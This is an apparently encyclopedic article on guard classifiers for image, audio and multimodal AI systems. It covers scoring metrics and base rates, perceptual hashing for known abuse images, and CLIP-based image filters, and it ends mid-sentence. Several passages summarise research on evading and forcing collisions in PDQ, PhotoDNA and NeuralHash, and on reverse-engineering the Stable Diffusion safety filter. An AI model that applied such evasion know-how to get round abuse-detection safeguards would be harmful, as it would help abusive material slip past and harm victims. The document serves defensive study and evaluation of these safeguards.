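# Guard classifiers for images, audio and mixed media in AI systems

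## What a guard classifier does and how it is scored

A guard classifier, or guard, is a separate model that checks the inputs or outputs of an AI system and labels them safe or unsafe under a safety policy. The system it checks, called the guarded model, may be a chatbot, an image generator or a voice assistant. Companies that run these systems use guards to stop weapons instructions, sexual images of real people, encouragement of self-harm and similar material. Early guards for chatbots read only text. By 2024 many chatbots accepted photographs, but most guards still did not. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) pointed out this gap in *Llama Guard 3 Vision* and presented a guard from Meta that accepted photographs. Developers have since built guards for video, speech and other sound, alone or mixed with text.

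### One request through a guarded system

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of several objects on a table and types "how do I buy this". The guarded model is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Before it runs, the guard checks the photograph and the question, which is called prompt classification. If the verdict is "unsafe", the operator's software can refuse at once. Otherwise, the guarded model writes an answer, and in response classification the guard judges that answer with the photograph and question as context.

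Chi and colleagues use this request to show why checking the prompt is harder than checking the response. If there is a lamp and a handgun on the table, neither the photograph nor the question shows which one the user wants. The response usually makes this clear because it discusses one object or the other. On Meta's internal test set, their guard caught 62.3% of harmful prompts and 91.6% of harmful responses, and they recommend checking the response in ambiguous cases like this. The drawback is that the guarded model has to generate the response first, and the user then has to wait while the guard checks it.

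An image generator needs a check on its output as well as the request, since an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a pipeline in which a language model checks the request before it reaches the generator. A second model, which reads both text and images, then checks everything that goes into the generator, including any photograph the user wants to edit, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI runs safety models on the prompt, the frames of the output video and a transcript of its audio.

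Live speech fits this sequence less neatly because there is no finished item to hold back. GPT-Live-1, a voice model from July 2026, listens and talks at the same time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the system checks both the user's and the model's speech during the conversation. When it detects possibly unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. Some checks on speech do not depend on the words. For the earlier GPT-4o, OpenAI used an output classifier to detect whether the generated voice had drifted from the allowed preset voices.

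A verdict has no effect until software or a person acts on it. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can request moderation scores along with an answer, but the guarded model still generates normally, and OpenAI tells them to review the scores before displaying the output. OpenAI's suggested actions include filtering the content, sending it to a human reviewer, and intervening with the account that submitted it.

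### From content to a verdict

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, write the guard as a function. Its inputs are the user's query Q, the response R if there is one yet, and a harm taxonomy T, the list of defined categories that the guard is to flag:

(label of Q, label of R, category) = G(Q, R, T)

Each label is either "safe" or "unsafe". The category is empty when both labels are "safe", and the guard gives no label for R when it judges a prompt alone. *OmniGuard* (Zhu, Wen et al., 2025) uses nearly the same definition for any mixture of text, images, video and audio, and adds a written explanation to the output. Both definitions make the policy an input, so "unsafe" always means unsafe under a particular list of rules. Two guards with different policies can therefore label the same photograph differently, even when both correctly identify what it shows.

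The prompt for Llama Guard 3 Vision contains a numbered list of unsafe categories, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's, the conversation with its image, and the required output format. The guard replies "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a line listing the violated categories. During training, Chi and colleagues shuffled the category numbers and left out random categories that the example did not violate, so that the guard would learn to use the list in the prompt instead of memorising one.

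A modern image guard usually includes a vision encoder and a language model. The vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, which the language model processes together with the text. Llama Guard 3 Vision rescales each picture into four chunks of 560 by 560 pixels at the encoding stage, and any detail lost there can't affect the verdict. In an audio guard, an audio encoder replaces the vision encoder or works alongside it.

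The last part produces the verdict. Some guards answer in words, assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the probability of "unsafe" where the verdict should appear can serve as a score. Other guards replace the word prediction with a classification head, a small final layer that outputs one number per category. A commercial service's output may not reveal which design it uses. For example, the model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns an overall flag and, for each category, a flag, a score and the type of input (text or image) that triggered the flag.

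A score becomes a decision when someone picks a threshold. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a developer documentation page, gives a sample rule that acts on content with a violence score above 0.5, in addition to anything OpenAI flags. Without any change to the guard itself, lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the opposite.

A classifier whose scores separate harmful from harmless content can still make errors if the rule that turns scores into actions is badly chosen. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens text for fraud and abuse, on synthetic messages. For gambling harm in English, the service's risk score ranked every harmful message above every harmless one, but its recommended actions missed 14.4% of the harmful messages. A suitable cut-off on the risk score would have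 made no errors on this test set.

### Why operators keep the guard separate

An alternative to a guard is to train the guarded model to refuse. Operators commonly do both, as OpenAI did for GPT-Live-1, because refusal training has drawbacks when used alone. Zhu and colleagues argue that safety training takes development time and computing power, can weaken a model's reasoning, and has to be repeated at great expense whenever someone finds a new fault. A guard leaves the guarded model's parameters unchanged, so the operator can replace the guard, retrain it or move its threshold in an afternoon without changing the product that customers use. An auditor can also test the guard on labelled examples without running the guarded model. An attacker has to defeat two models, although a single altered image can sometimes defeat both.

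Adding a guard classifier means running a second model, which takes time and makes its own mistakes. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety called the Columbia Convening, lists added delay and memory use among the drawbacks, and singles out phones with little memory as a problem. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which handles images, is built on a model with 11 billion parameters, so checking both the prompt and the response means running a model of that size twice for one answer. According to the same proceedings, safety classifiers also often over-trigger on content related to marginalised groups. A user whose harmless question is refused cannot tell which of the two models refused it.

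### Recall, precision, false positive rate and F1

A guard can err by passing a harmful item or by flagging a harmless one. Four measures describe how often it does so:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower of the two.

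None of these measures is enough on its own. On the prompts in Meta's test set, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o mini, instructed to act as a guard, reached a recall of 94.3%, compared with 62.3% for Llama Guard 3 Vision. It also flagged 68.1% of the harmless prompts, compared with 5.2% for Llama Guard 3 Vision. Some of this is an artefact, because OpenAI's interface sometimes refused the classification request itself and Chi and colleagues counted each refusal as a verdict of "unsafe". The F1 score was 0.643 for GPT-4o mini and 0.733 for Llama Guard 3 Vision, but the higher score doesn't show that Llama Guard 3 Vision missed more than a third of the harmful prompts.

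The same pattern appears in *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for text moderators. Four dedicated guards all raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, which flagged 32.9% of harmless items. But two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. An operator who looked only at false alarms could choose a guard that misses many harmful items.

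### What happens when harm is rare

Most of what people send to an AI system is harmless, which greatly lowers a guard's precision. For example, if 1,000 of a million items are harmful, a guard with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02 catches 900 of them. It also wrongly flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless items. Of its 20,880 alarms, 900 are correct, a precision of about 4%, so reviewers open about 22 false alarms for every real case.

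Now give the same guard a million test items of which half are harmful.

| | Live traffic, 1 in 1,000 harmful | Test set, half harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| True alarms | 900 | 450,000 |
| False alarms | 19,980 | 10,000 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Precision | 4.3% | 97.8% |
| F1 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

Recall looks only at harmful items and the false positive rate only at harmless ones, so neither depends on how the tester mixed the two. Precision does. With p for the share of harmful items, it equals

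p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

and when p is small, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. F1 contains precision and falls with it. Plain accuracy, the share of all items that the guard labels correctly, is worse than useless here. The guard above has an accuracy of 98.0% on the live traffic, and a guard that flags nothing whatever would have 99.9%. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a study of automated content analysis, calls accuracy on its own meaningless in most instances, partly for this reason.

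Another common summary, ROC AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It does not change with the base rate either, so it does not show how low precision can be when attacks are rare. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks. If 1 in 1,000 interactions is an attack, even a false alarm rate of 0.1% leaves precision at 47.4%.

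Test sets for guards seldom resemble live traffic. The precision, recall and false positive rate that Chi and colleagues report imply that about 41% of the prompts and 30% of the responses in Meta's test set were harmful. Llama Guard 3 Vision had a precision of 89.1% on those prompts and 96.1% on those responses. If its recall and false positive rate stayed the same in traffic with 1 harmful item in 1,000, its precision would be roughly 1% on prompts and 5% on responses. Precision and F1 from such a test set therefore shouldn't be read as forecasts. A high share of harmful items is still acceptable in a test set, and it is sensible in training, since a guard that saw one harmful example in a thousand would learn little about harmful content. Yu and colleagues deliberately balanced their 87,000 samples between safe and unsafe, and between text, images and the two together.

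Direct evidence of the drop comes mainly from text guards, though the arithmetic is the same for images and audio. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish guard, cites measurements on real user traffic in which a few percent of inputs were harmful. On that traffic, two broad guards, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B and HerBERT-PL-Guard, had a precision of 11.4% and 31.6%, while a narrower one, Bielik Guard, reached 77.7%. Broad guards of this kind score well on F1 on a test set that is 43.7% harmful. Differing definitions of harm can explain part of such a gap, because a guard whose taxonomy includes privacy or elections will flag items that a narrower taxonomy counts as harmless.

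A false positive rate low enough for detecting rare harm is also hard to measure. In the study of Tuteliq Detect, which the software firm ImproveIT Solutions commissioned and funded, precision on the balanced English sets ranged from 95.7% to 100%. Three of the six categories produced no false alarms, but each had fewer than 120 harmless messages, and zero errors in a sample that small are compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 3.2%. Tuzhykov therefore calculated cautious lower bounds for precision, assuming 1% of messages are harmful, and got between 8% and 20%. By the same formula, a tester would need about 3,800 harmless items with no false alarms to bring the upper limit on the false positive rate down to 0.1%.

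Those items should come from the operator's own traffic, because harmless content differs between operators and guards wrongly flag unexpected parts of it. In *Clio* (2024), Anthropic grouped real conversations that its safety classifiers had flagged. The false alarms included programming questions close to computer security and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, which few people would think to include in a test set.

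The share of harmful items is also uncertain and varies enormously by type of harm, so 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) describes a platform where about 5% of accounts were abusive in some way. It contrasts these with accounts tied to child sexual abuse, which are probably orders of magnitude rarer, so detecting them with the same precision takes a far better classifier. The base rate also affects the number of misses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates exposure to each kind of harm by multiplying how often models fail to refuse requests for it by how often those requests occur in a collection of real chatbot conversations. Models refused requests for sexual content about as often as requests involving violence and extremism, but estimated exposure to sexual content was about ten times higher because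 users ask for it more.

The precision an operator needs depends on what follows an alarm. A precision of 4% may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second, slower check, but it is a poor basis for suspending accounts. E-mail providers, according to *Do You See What I See?*, regard a false positive rate above roughly 0.1% as too high for a spam filter, and the 2% rate in the example is twenty times that. A second check helps because harm is more common among flagged items. If another guard with the same error rates examined the 20,880 alarms in the example, and its errors were independent of the first guard's, it would keep 810 true alarms and about 400 false ones, a precision of 67%. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because real guards often share training data and base models and tend to make mistakes on the same items. The second check would also miss 90 of the harmful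 items that the first guard caught.

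## Matching known abusive images by perceptual hash, 2009 to 2024

Online platforms were checking uploaded photographs for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) long before anyone built guards for chatbots. The first automated check to spread widely was PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with Dartmouth College in 2009. It recognises copies of particular images and does not judge what a picture shows. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and similar organisations keep databases of fingerprints of images that people have already identified as abusive, and share them with platforms. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) describes how a platform computes the fingerprint of each upload, compares it with the database and reports any match to NCMEC, which coordinates with the police.

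Matching suits a harm this rare because a well-designed fingerprint seldom matches an unrelated image, which avoids most of the false alarms a classifier would raise. Matching also spares people from looking at the same pictures again. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) estimate in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* that Australian police staff view already known material hundreds of thousands of times a year because their software fails to recognise it.

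### Why an ordinary hash is not enough

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Police and platforms have long used cryptographic hash functions, such as MD5 and SHA-1, to find exact copies. These functions are useless for finding altered copies, because changing one bit of a file produces a completely different hash. Images change constantly as people share them. Offenders add text or a watermark, and the services that carry an image may convert it to another format, which changes the hash even though the picture looks the same.

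A perceptual hash is computed from how a picture looks on screen. Similar pictures get similar hashes, so software can measure how far apart two hashes are instead of checking whether they are identical.

### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced the release of PDQ, a perceptual hash whose code anyone can read. Cole (2026), in *Similarity at scale*, and the software documentation on pkg.go.dev set out the same sequence:

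1. Shrink the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels and convert it to greyscale.
2. Blur it and shrink it again, to 64 by 64.
3. Apply a discrete cosine transform. This rewrites the grid of pixels as a sum of wave patterns, with one number (a coefficient) for the strength of each pattern. Keep only the 16 by 16 block of coefficients for the slowest waves, which describe the broad areas of light and dark, and drop the fine detail.
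4. Find the median of these 256 coefficients. Write 1 for each coefficient above it and 0 for each of the others.

The software compares two hashes by counting the bits that differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. According to Dalins and colleagues, PDQ's developers recommend treating a distance of 30 or less as a match, though the limit given on pkg.go.dev is 31. The hashes of two unrelated images differ in about half of their 256 bits, so their distance averages 128.

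A toy version with eight coefficients and a cut-off of 2 bits shows a match and a miss.

| Image | Coefficients | Median | Bits | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41, 7, −12, 15, −3, −20, 2, −8 | −0.5 | 11010010 | 0 |
| Recompressed copy | 40, 8, −11, 14, 1, −19, −2, −9 | −0.5 | 11011000 | 2 |
| Mirrored copy | −41, 7, 12, 15, 3, −20, −2, −8 | 0.5 | 01111000 | 4 |

Recompression changes every coefficient slightly, but only the two closest to the median cross it, so the copy still matches. Mirroring reverses the sign of the coefficient for every wave pattern that is not symmetrical from left to right. Half the patterns are asymmetrical in this way, so half the bits change. A person would recognise the mirrored copy at once, but its hash is as far from the original's as an unrelated picture's would be.

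Real hashes behave in the same way. In an example that Cole reproduces, compressing a picture changed 2 of the 256 bits in its hash, shrinking it changed 10, adding noise changed 14, and trimming 10 pixels changed 18. All four copies match the original under the usual cut-off. The hash of a different picture differed by 120 bits.

### PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

The other two widely discussed hashes are less open. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2024) note that developers usually keep the designs of perceptual hashes secret, unlike those of cryptographic hashes. The hash lengths below come from *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024).

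| Hash | Released | Length | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Microsoft, 2009 | 1,152 bits | No official code. Outsiders published a likely description, and a working copy leaked in 2021 |
| PDQ | Facebook, 2019 | 256 bits | The full algorithm and code |
| NeuralHash | Apple, 2021 | 96 bits | A technical summary. Researchers extracted the first version from Apple devices, but details of the latest remain confidential |

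More than 70 companies use PhotoDNA, according to Madden and colleagues. Microsoft gives it free to police forces and others who sign a licence agreement, and its use is largely limited to organisations that deal directly with child abuse material. The secrecy has held back independent testing. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, call PhotoDNA the de facto standard for detecting CSAM, but they left it out of a test on a million images because they could not readily get it.

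NeuralHash replaces the hand-designed steps with a neural network. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the network from a Mac and described how it works. It has 1.8 million parameters and turns a 360 by 360 pixel image into 128 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. Each of the hash's 96 bits records which side of a different fixed plane the point falls on. Apple trained the network to place altered copies of a picture close together and different pictures far apart, so NeuralHash is still a matching tool and not a classifier of abuse.

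### What ordinary edits do to a hash

McKeown and Buchanan altered 250,000 photographs in seven ways and measured how many bits changed in their hashes. PDQ's cut-off of 30 bits is about 12% of its hash.

| Change to the image | Average share of PDQ bits changed | Average share of NeuralHash bits changed |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 1% | 1% |
| Windows thumbnail | 7% | 8% |
| Small watermark | 10% | 6% |
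| 5% cropped from each edge | 33% | 6% |
| Black border | 39% | 8% |
| Mirroring | 50% | 28% |
| (A different image) | 50% | 50% |

PDQ and NeuralHash both still match images after the changes that ordinary sharing makes to them. Unlike PDQ, NeuralHash also matches images that have been cropped or given a border. Neither handles mirrored images well.

Dalins and colleagues, of the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, tested PDQ on 225,887 real abuse images from ten investigations. PDQ still matched 99.96% of the copies after a change of file format. It missed just over half of the images when a large opaque logo covered one corner, and cropping away even less than 5% of a picture could prevent a match. PDQ can compute extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions of an image, but using them to catch cropped copies would require raising the cut-off for a match to nearly 60, which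 slows searches and produces more false matches.

The usual cut-off of 30 bits leaves a wide margin against such false matches. In McKeown and Buchanan's 50 million comparisons of different photographs, PDQ distances averaged 128 bits with a standard deviation of about 8, which puts the cut-off almost 12 standard deviations below the average. The closest pair was only 10 bits apart, but they had removed only exact duplicates, so that pair may have been two nearly identical shots.

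Video is harder to match than still images. Facebook released a companion tool, TMK+PDQF, which combines a version of PDQ for individual frames with a measure of how the frames change over time. It recognised videos after changes of format and quality, but adding a five-second title screen at the start greatly reduced its success on the 3,366 videos that Dalins and colleagues tested.

### Evasion and forced collisions

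None of these edits takes any skill. Someone who can compute the hash can also search for an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the image chosen to make the system err. The change can stop a known abusive image from matching (evasion) or make a harmless image match an entry in the database (a forced collision). Collisions could get an innocent person flagged for receiving a picture, or flood human reviewers with false alarms.

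Struppek and colleagues tested both forced collisions and evasion on NeuralHash, with full access to the network. They used 10,000 ordinary photographs, with the hashes of 20,580 dog pictures standing in for the abuse database. They forced a collision for 90.81% of the photographs, and the changes were often hard to notice. In the evasion test they changed the hash of every photograph. Changing a single bit counted as success, though a system with any tolerance would ignore so small a change. When they repeated the test and required more than half of the bits to change, they still succeeded every time. Image quality fell only slightly. NeuralHash, which had survived ordinary cropping and borders better than the other hashes, was thus easy to defeat for anyone with a copy of its network.

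Studies disagree about how well perceptual hashes resist an attacker who can only submit images and read their hashes. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) reported that current systems for scanning on users' devices were not robust. Madden and colleagues argue that such studies made the attacker's task too easy. They tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and a newer version of NeuralHash on 100 images, limited how much the picture could change, and allowed at most 5,000 trial hashes per image. Every attempt to match a chosen hash to within 10% of its bits failed. They report that earlier attacks had success rates of 83% on PhotoDNA and 100% on PDQ, but with a 30% tolerance and hundreds of thousands or millions of trials.

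Their case is much weaker on evasion. They count an evasion as successful only if at least 30% of the bits change, and even by that standard their best attacks succeeded on 92% of images against PhotoDNA, compared with 28% for NeuralHash and 1% for PDQ. The 30% threshold understates the risk for PDQ, because an evader needs only to pass the operator's cut-off, which is about 12% of the bits. The best attack changed at least 10% of PDQ's bits in 64% of images and at least 20% in 10% of images, so the practical success rate is between 10% and 64%. A limit on trials also means little for PDQ, since anyone can run its public code on their own computer as often as they like.

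Madden and colleagues also propose flipping some hash bits at random as a defence, so that the attacker cannot tell which changes are working. With 10% of the bits flipped, the best result against PhotoDNA fell from 92% to 27%. But the same flips would also push honest copies away from the originals, using up about 26 of the 30 bits of tolerance in PDQ.

Later work casts doubt on the more reassuring view of PhotoDNA. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report finding collisions in PhotoDNA and NeuralHash without using knowledge of their internals. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) reconstructed how PhotoDNA works and used this to attack it. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of these attacks affect the version now in use.

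### Recovering pictures from hashes

Perceptual hashes also raise a privacy problem, because a hash based on a picture's appearance necessarily reveals something about the picture. Struppek and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of 85 categories an image belonged to from its NeuralHash alone. It was right 8.76% of the time, compared with 1.18% for random guessing. One hash reveals little, but someone with many hashes from the same person could form a general idea of that person's pictures.

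Hawkes and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct images from their hashes, using 1,000 celebrity portraits and inexpensive hardware. For PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and a simpler hash called aHash, the network produced faces that often shared the hair colour, hair length and face shape of the original. This matters for Take It Down, an NCMEC service through which people can report intimate images taken of them before they were 18. Only the image's PDQ hash leaves the user's device, and NCMEC told users on the site that nobody could recreate the image from the hash. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice about their findings in 2023 and had received no reply when they published.

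Madden and colleagues ran a similar experiment and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They recovered rough faces from PhotoDNA hashes but could not match them to the people in the original images, and they recovered nothing meaningful from hashes of a varied set of photographs. They attributed the earlier successes to the training images, because a network trained only on portraits will produce a portrait from any hash.

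Measurements by Hawkes and colleagues partly support this objection. They scored each reconstruction by the share of hash bits it had in common with the original. Unrelated images also share about half their bits, which weakens the researchers' argument that even a score of 50% means half the image's features are correct. Scored with PDQ, reconstructions from PDQ hashes averaged 54.8%, barely above that level, while those from PhotoDNA hashes averaged 61.3%. The hashes seem to leak a general likeness, at least for portraits, rather than a usable copy of the photograph. Even a likeness may be too much for someone who has reported an intimate image.

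### Apple's plan to scan on the device

Server-side matching works only if the platform can see the images. End-to-end encryption prevents this, because only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would use NeuralHash to check photographs on users' devices before uploading them to iCloud. The devices would hold an encrypted copy of the database, and a cryptographic protocol would compare the hashes without revealing those that did not match.

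Privacy groups objected strongly, mainly because users could not inspect the database and so could not know whether a government had pressured Apple or NCMEC into adding hashes of political images. Moving the check onto the device also gave attackers access to the neural network, which is how researchers were able to test it so thoroughly. Apple abandoned the plan, and in August 2023 it said it could not build such a system without endangering its users' security and privacy. The wider dispute over scanning rules continued.

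### Images that no database contains

Better engineering could fix some of these weaknesses, for example by making a hash tolerate mirroring or resist a particular attack. But the hash would still find only copies of images that someone has already discovered, judged and added to the database. Take It Down shortens that process by letting people report an image before it spreads, but they need to have the image to do so.

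Hash matching can't detect a new abusive image, whether photographed or AI-generated, because the database has no entry for it. Under PDQ, the hash of any new image, abusive or innocent, will differ from each entry by about 128 bits, so raising the cut-off doesn't help. To detect new abusive images, a platform needs a classifier that judges what the picture shows, but false alarms then become a problem, which matching largely avoids.

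## Image filters and the Hateful Memes test, 2020 to 2024

An image classifier learns from labelled examples what harmful pictures tend to look like. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes several that were in common use. The simplest, NudeNet, is an image network trained from scratch on 160,000 labelled pictures, and it detects only nudity. Commercial services were a little broader. Google's SafeSearch rated pictures for adult, racy, violent, medical and spoof content, while Microsoft's service covered only adult and racy material. Extending a classifier like NudeNet to a new kind of harm means collecting and labelling another large set of unpleasant pictures.

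### Comparing a picture with a phrase

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, made new filters much cheaper to build. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million pictures with captions from the web. The training task was to work out which caption belonged to which picture, so the vector for a picture ends up close to the vector for a phrase that describes it. Closeness here means cosine similarity. For a picture x and a phrase z,

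similarity(x, z) = (image vector of x · text vector of z) / (length of the first × length of the second)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A developer can therefore build a crude filter without training a model, by choosing some phrases and checking how close a picture is to each.

Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) describe an image filter called Q16 in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*. The filter is named after a question in a questionnaire for people who publish datasets, which asks whether the data might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. They first compared each picture with two sentences, one saying that it was about something positive and the other that it was about something negative. This worked about as well as ordinary image networks with a final layer trained on labelled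 pictures. They then dropped the sentences and used an optimiser to adjust the two text vectors directly to best separate the labelled pictures, leaving the image and text encoders unchanged. Sixty labelled pictures were enough to pass 90% accuracy. With about 1,500, Q16 reached 96.3%, compared with 78% to 85% for the ordinary networks.

That figure applies to clear cases. The labels came from 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good, and Schramowski and colleagues left out the 1,267 with middling ratings. They also warned that the filter might mainly reflect the raters' norms. When they ran Q16 over ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million pictures, it flagged 40,501 of them. Some were disturbing pictures that an earlier manual survey had missed, but 397 showed spiders, and the most common subjects were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers.

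Schramowski and colleagues wanted a person to review the pictures Q16 flagged and advised against deleting any based on its output alone. Other researchers nevertheless adopted it as an automatic test of whether image generators were safe. *LlavaGuard* (2024), which introduced a later guard, reports a manual check in which Q16 failed to distinguish harmless pictures of weapons from illegal ones.

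### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022, with a filter on its output. The filter had no documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code how it operated:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into a vector.
2. The software compares this vector with three "special care" concepts. If it is close to any of them, the software lowers the thresholds used in the next step.
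3. It computes the cosine similarity between the picture and each of 17 other concepts, every one of which has its own threshold.
4. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold for one concept is 0.20 and a picture scores 0.19. The picture passes. If it also comes close to a special care concept, the threshold drops to 0.18 and the software blocks it.

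Stability AI had published the concepts only as vectors, without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues ran lists of likely words through CLIP's text encoder and looked for matching vectors. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sex, and the special care concepts all describe children. Nothing on the list concerns violence or gore, and the filter let violent pictures through, including some of children. The special care step could not block those because it only makes the filter stricter about sex.

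A violent picture can have low similarity to every concept on such a filter's list, so moving the thresholds mostly changes how many other pictures the filter blocks. The developer has to add a concept, which is easy enough for gore, but the list will still cover only the harms that someone thought to include. Each entry also depends on what CLIP associates with the words. Rando and colleagues asked for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of the 15 results, none of them explicit. It blocked none when they asked for Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" instead. CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump near the concept "NSFW" (not safe for work).

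The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to spare users explicit language. Hiding them also kept anyone building on Stable Diffusion from seeing that the filter did not check for violence.

### Memes that are hateful only as a whole

Filters of this kind score only the picture, but the harm sometimes comes from the caption, or from a picture and caption that each look harmless alone. Researchers at Facebook built a large test of the second case, called compositional harm, two years before Stable Diffusion appeared. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) worried that a model could do well on such a test without combining picture and caption. For example, it might learn that captions containing "black" or "white" are often hateful, and classify memes without using the picture.

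Their remedy was the benign confounder, a minimal change to the picture or the caption that turns a hateful meme into a harmless one. They illustrate it with a meme that is merely rude:

| Picture | Caption | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A skunk | "love the way you smell today" | Mean |
| Roses | "love the way you smell today" | Harmless |
| A skunk | "skunks have a very particular smell" | Harmless |

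A model given only the captions must label the first two rows the same, so it gets one wrong. A model given only the pictures likewise gets either the first or the third wrong. Summing separate suspicion scores for the picture and the caption could classify these three rows correctly, but this method fails over many memes because the compliment is suspicious only next to certain pictures.

Kiela and colleagues began with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States and removed duplicates and images that were not memes, which left 162,000. They then dropped memes that were not in English, broke other rules or contained slurs, since a slur could reveal the answer from the text alone. To avoid copyright problems, annotators looked for a stock photograph that preserved the meaning of each remaining meme and rebuilt the meme on it. Other annotators judged whether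 the new meme was hateful, meaning that it attacked people over a characteristic such as race, religion or disability. The team tried to build confounders for the hateful memes. The work took an average of 27 minutes per finished meme and produced exactly 10,000 memes.

Half the memes in the test set are hateful. In 40% of the set, the hate depends on the combination of picture and caption, and in 10% it is visible in one of them alone. Another 40% are confounders, half with changed pictures and half with changed captions, and the last 10% are ordinary harmless memes. The models received each caption as typed text, so they did not need OCR (software that reads words in an image).

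| | Accuracy | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained human annotators | 84.7% | – |
| Picture only | 52.7% | 0.54 |
| Caption only | 62.8% | 0.69 |
| Average of a picture score and a caption score | 63.2% | 0.69 |
| Best model that processes both together (Visual BERT) | 69.5% | 0.75 |

Using the picture alone was barely more accurate than guessing, which would score 50%, and averaging separate scores for the picture and the caption was barely more accurate than using the caption alone. Visual BERT, a model that processes words and regions of the picture in the same network, did better but was still 15 percentage points behind people. These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The gap was wider at launch, when the best accuracy was 64.73%, according to *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020). People had some difficulty too, as trained annotators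 disagreed with the official label on about one meme in seven.

Facebook also ran a competition on the dataset, which attracted 3,173 participants. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* describes the entry that came third. The organisers ranked entries on a new set of 2,000 memes, and *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) explains that some of the confounders in this set were included because Visual BERT had misclassified them. Competition scores therefore can't be compared directly with the launch figures.

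The confounders may have introduced their own shortcut. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) found that most hateful memes in the dataset were made harmless with a new caption that describes the picture, as in the third row of the skunk example. A model could learn from this that literal captions are safe, which would help much less with memes from elsewhere.

*SafetyPairs* (2025) still uses the basic idea, but applies it to pictures without captions. It uses an image editor to remove whatever makes a picture unsafe and leave the rest alone, producing 1,510 pairs of one unsafe and one safe picture.

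### Photographs and generated images

By 2024, filters trained on photographs were also screening the output of image generators, and general-purpose vision-language models offered an alternative. Qu and colleagues tested both. They searched a large web collection and a gallery of AI-generated pictures with 158 keywords for unsafe content, then labelled the results themselves. The UnsafeBench website lists 10,146 images, 5,060 from the web and 5,086 generated. The 4,048 unsafe images fall into 11 categories taken from OpenAI's 2022 content policy, including hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content, deception and spam.

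Five of the classifiers were dedicated filters: NudeNet, Q16, the Stable Diffusion checker, NSFW_Detector (CLIP with a layer trained to detect sexual images) and MultiHeaded (CLIP with layers trained on generated images). The other three were the vision-language models LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V. Qu and colleagues asked each of these about every image with three different prompts and took the majority answer. For sexual content, which most of the classifiers cover, the F1 scores were:

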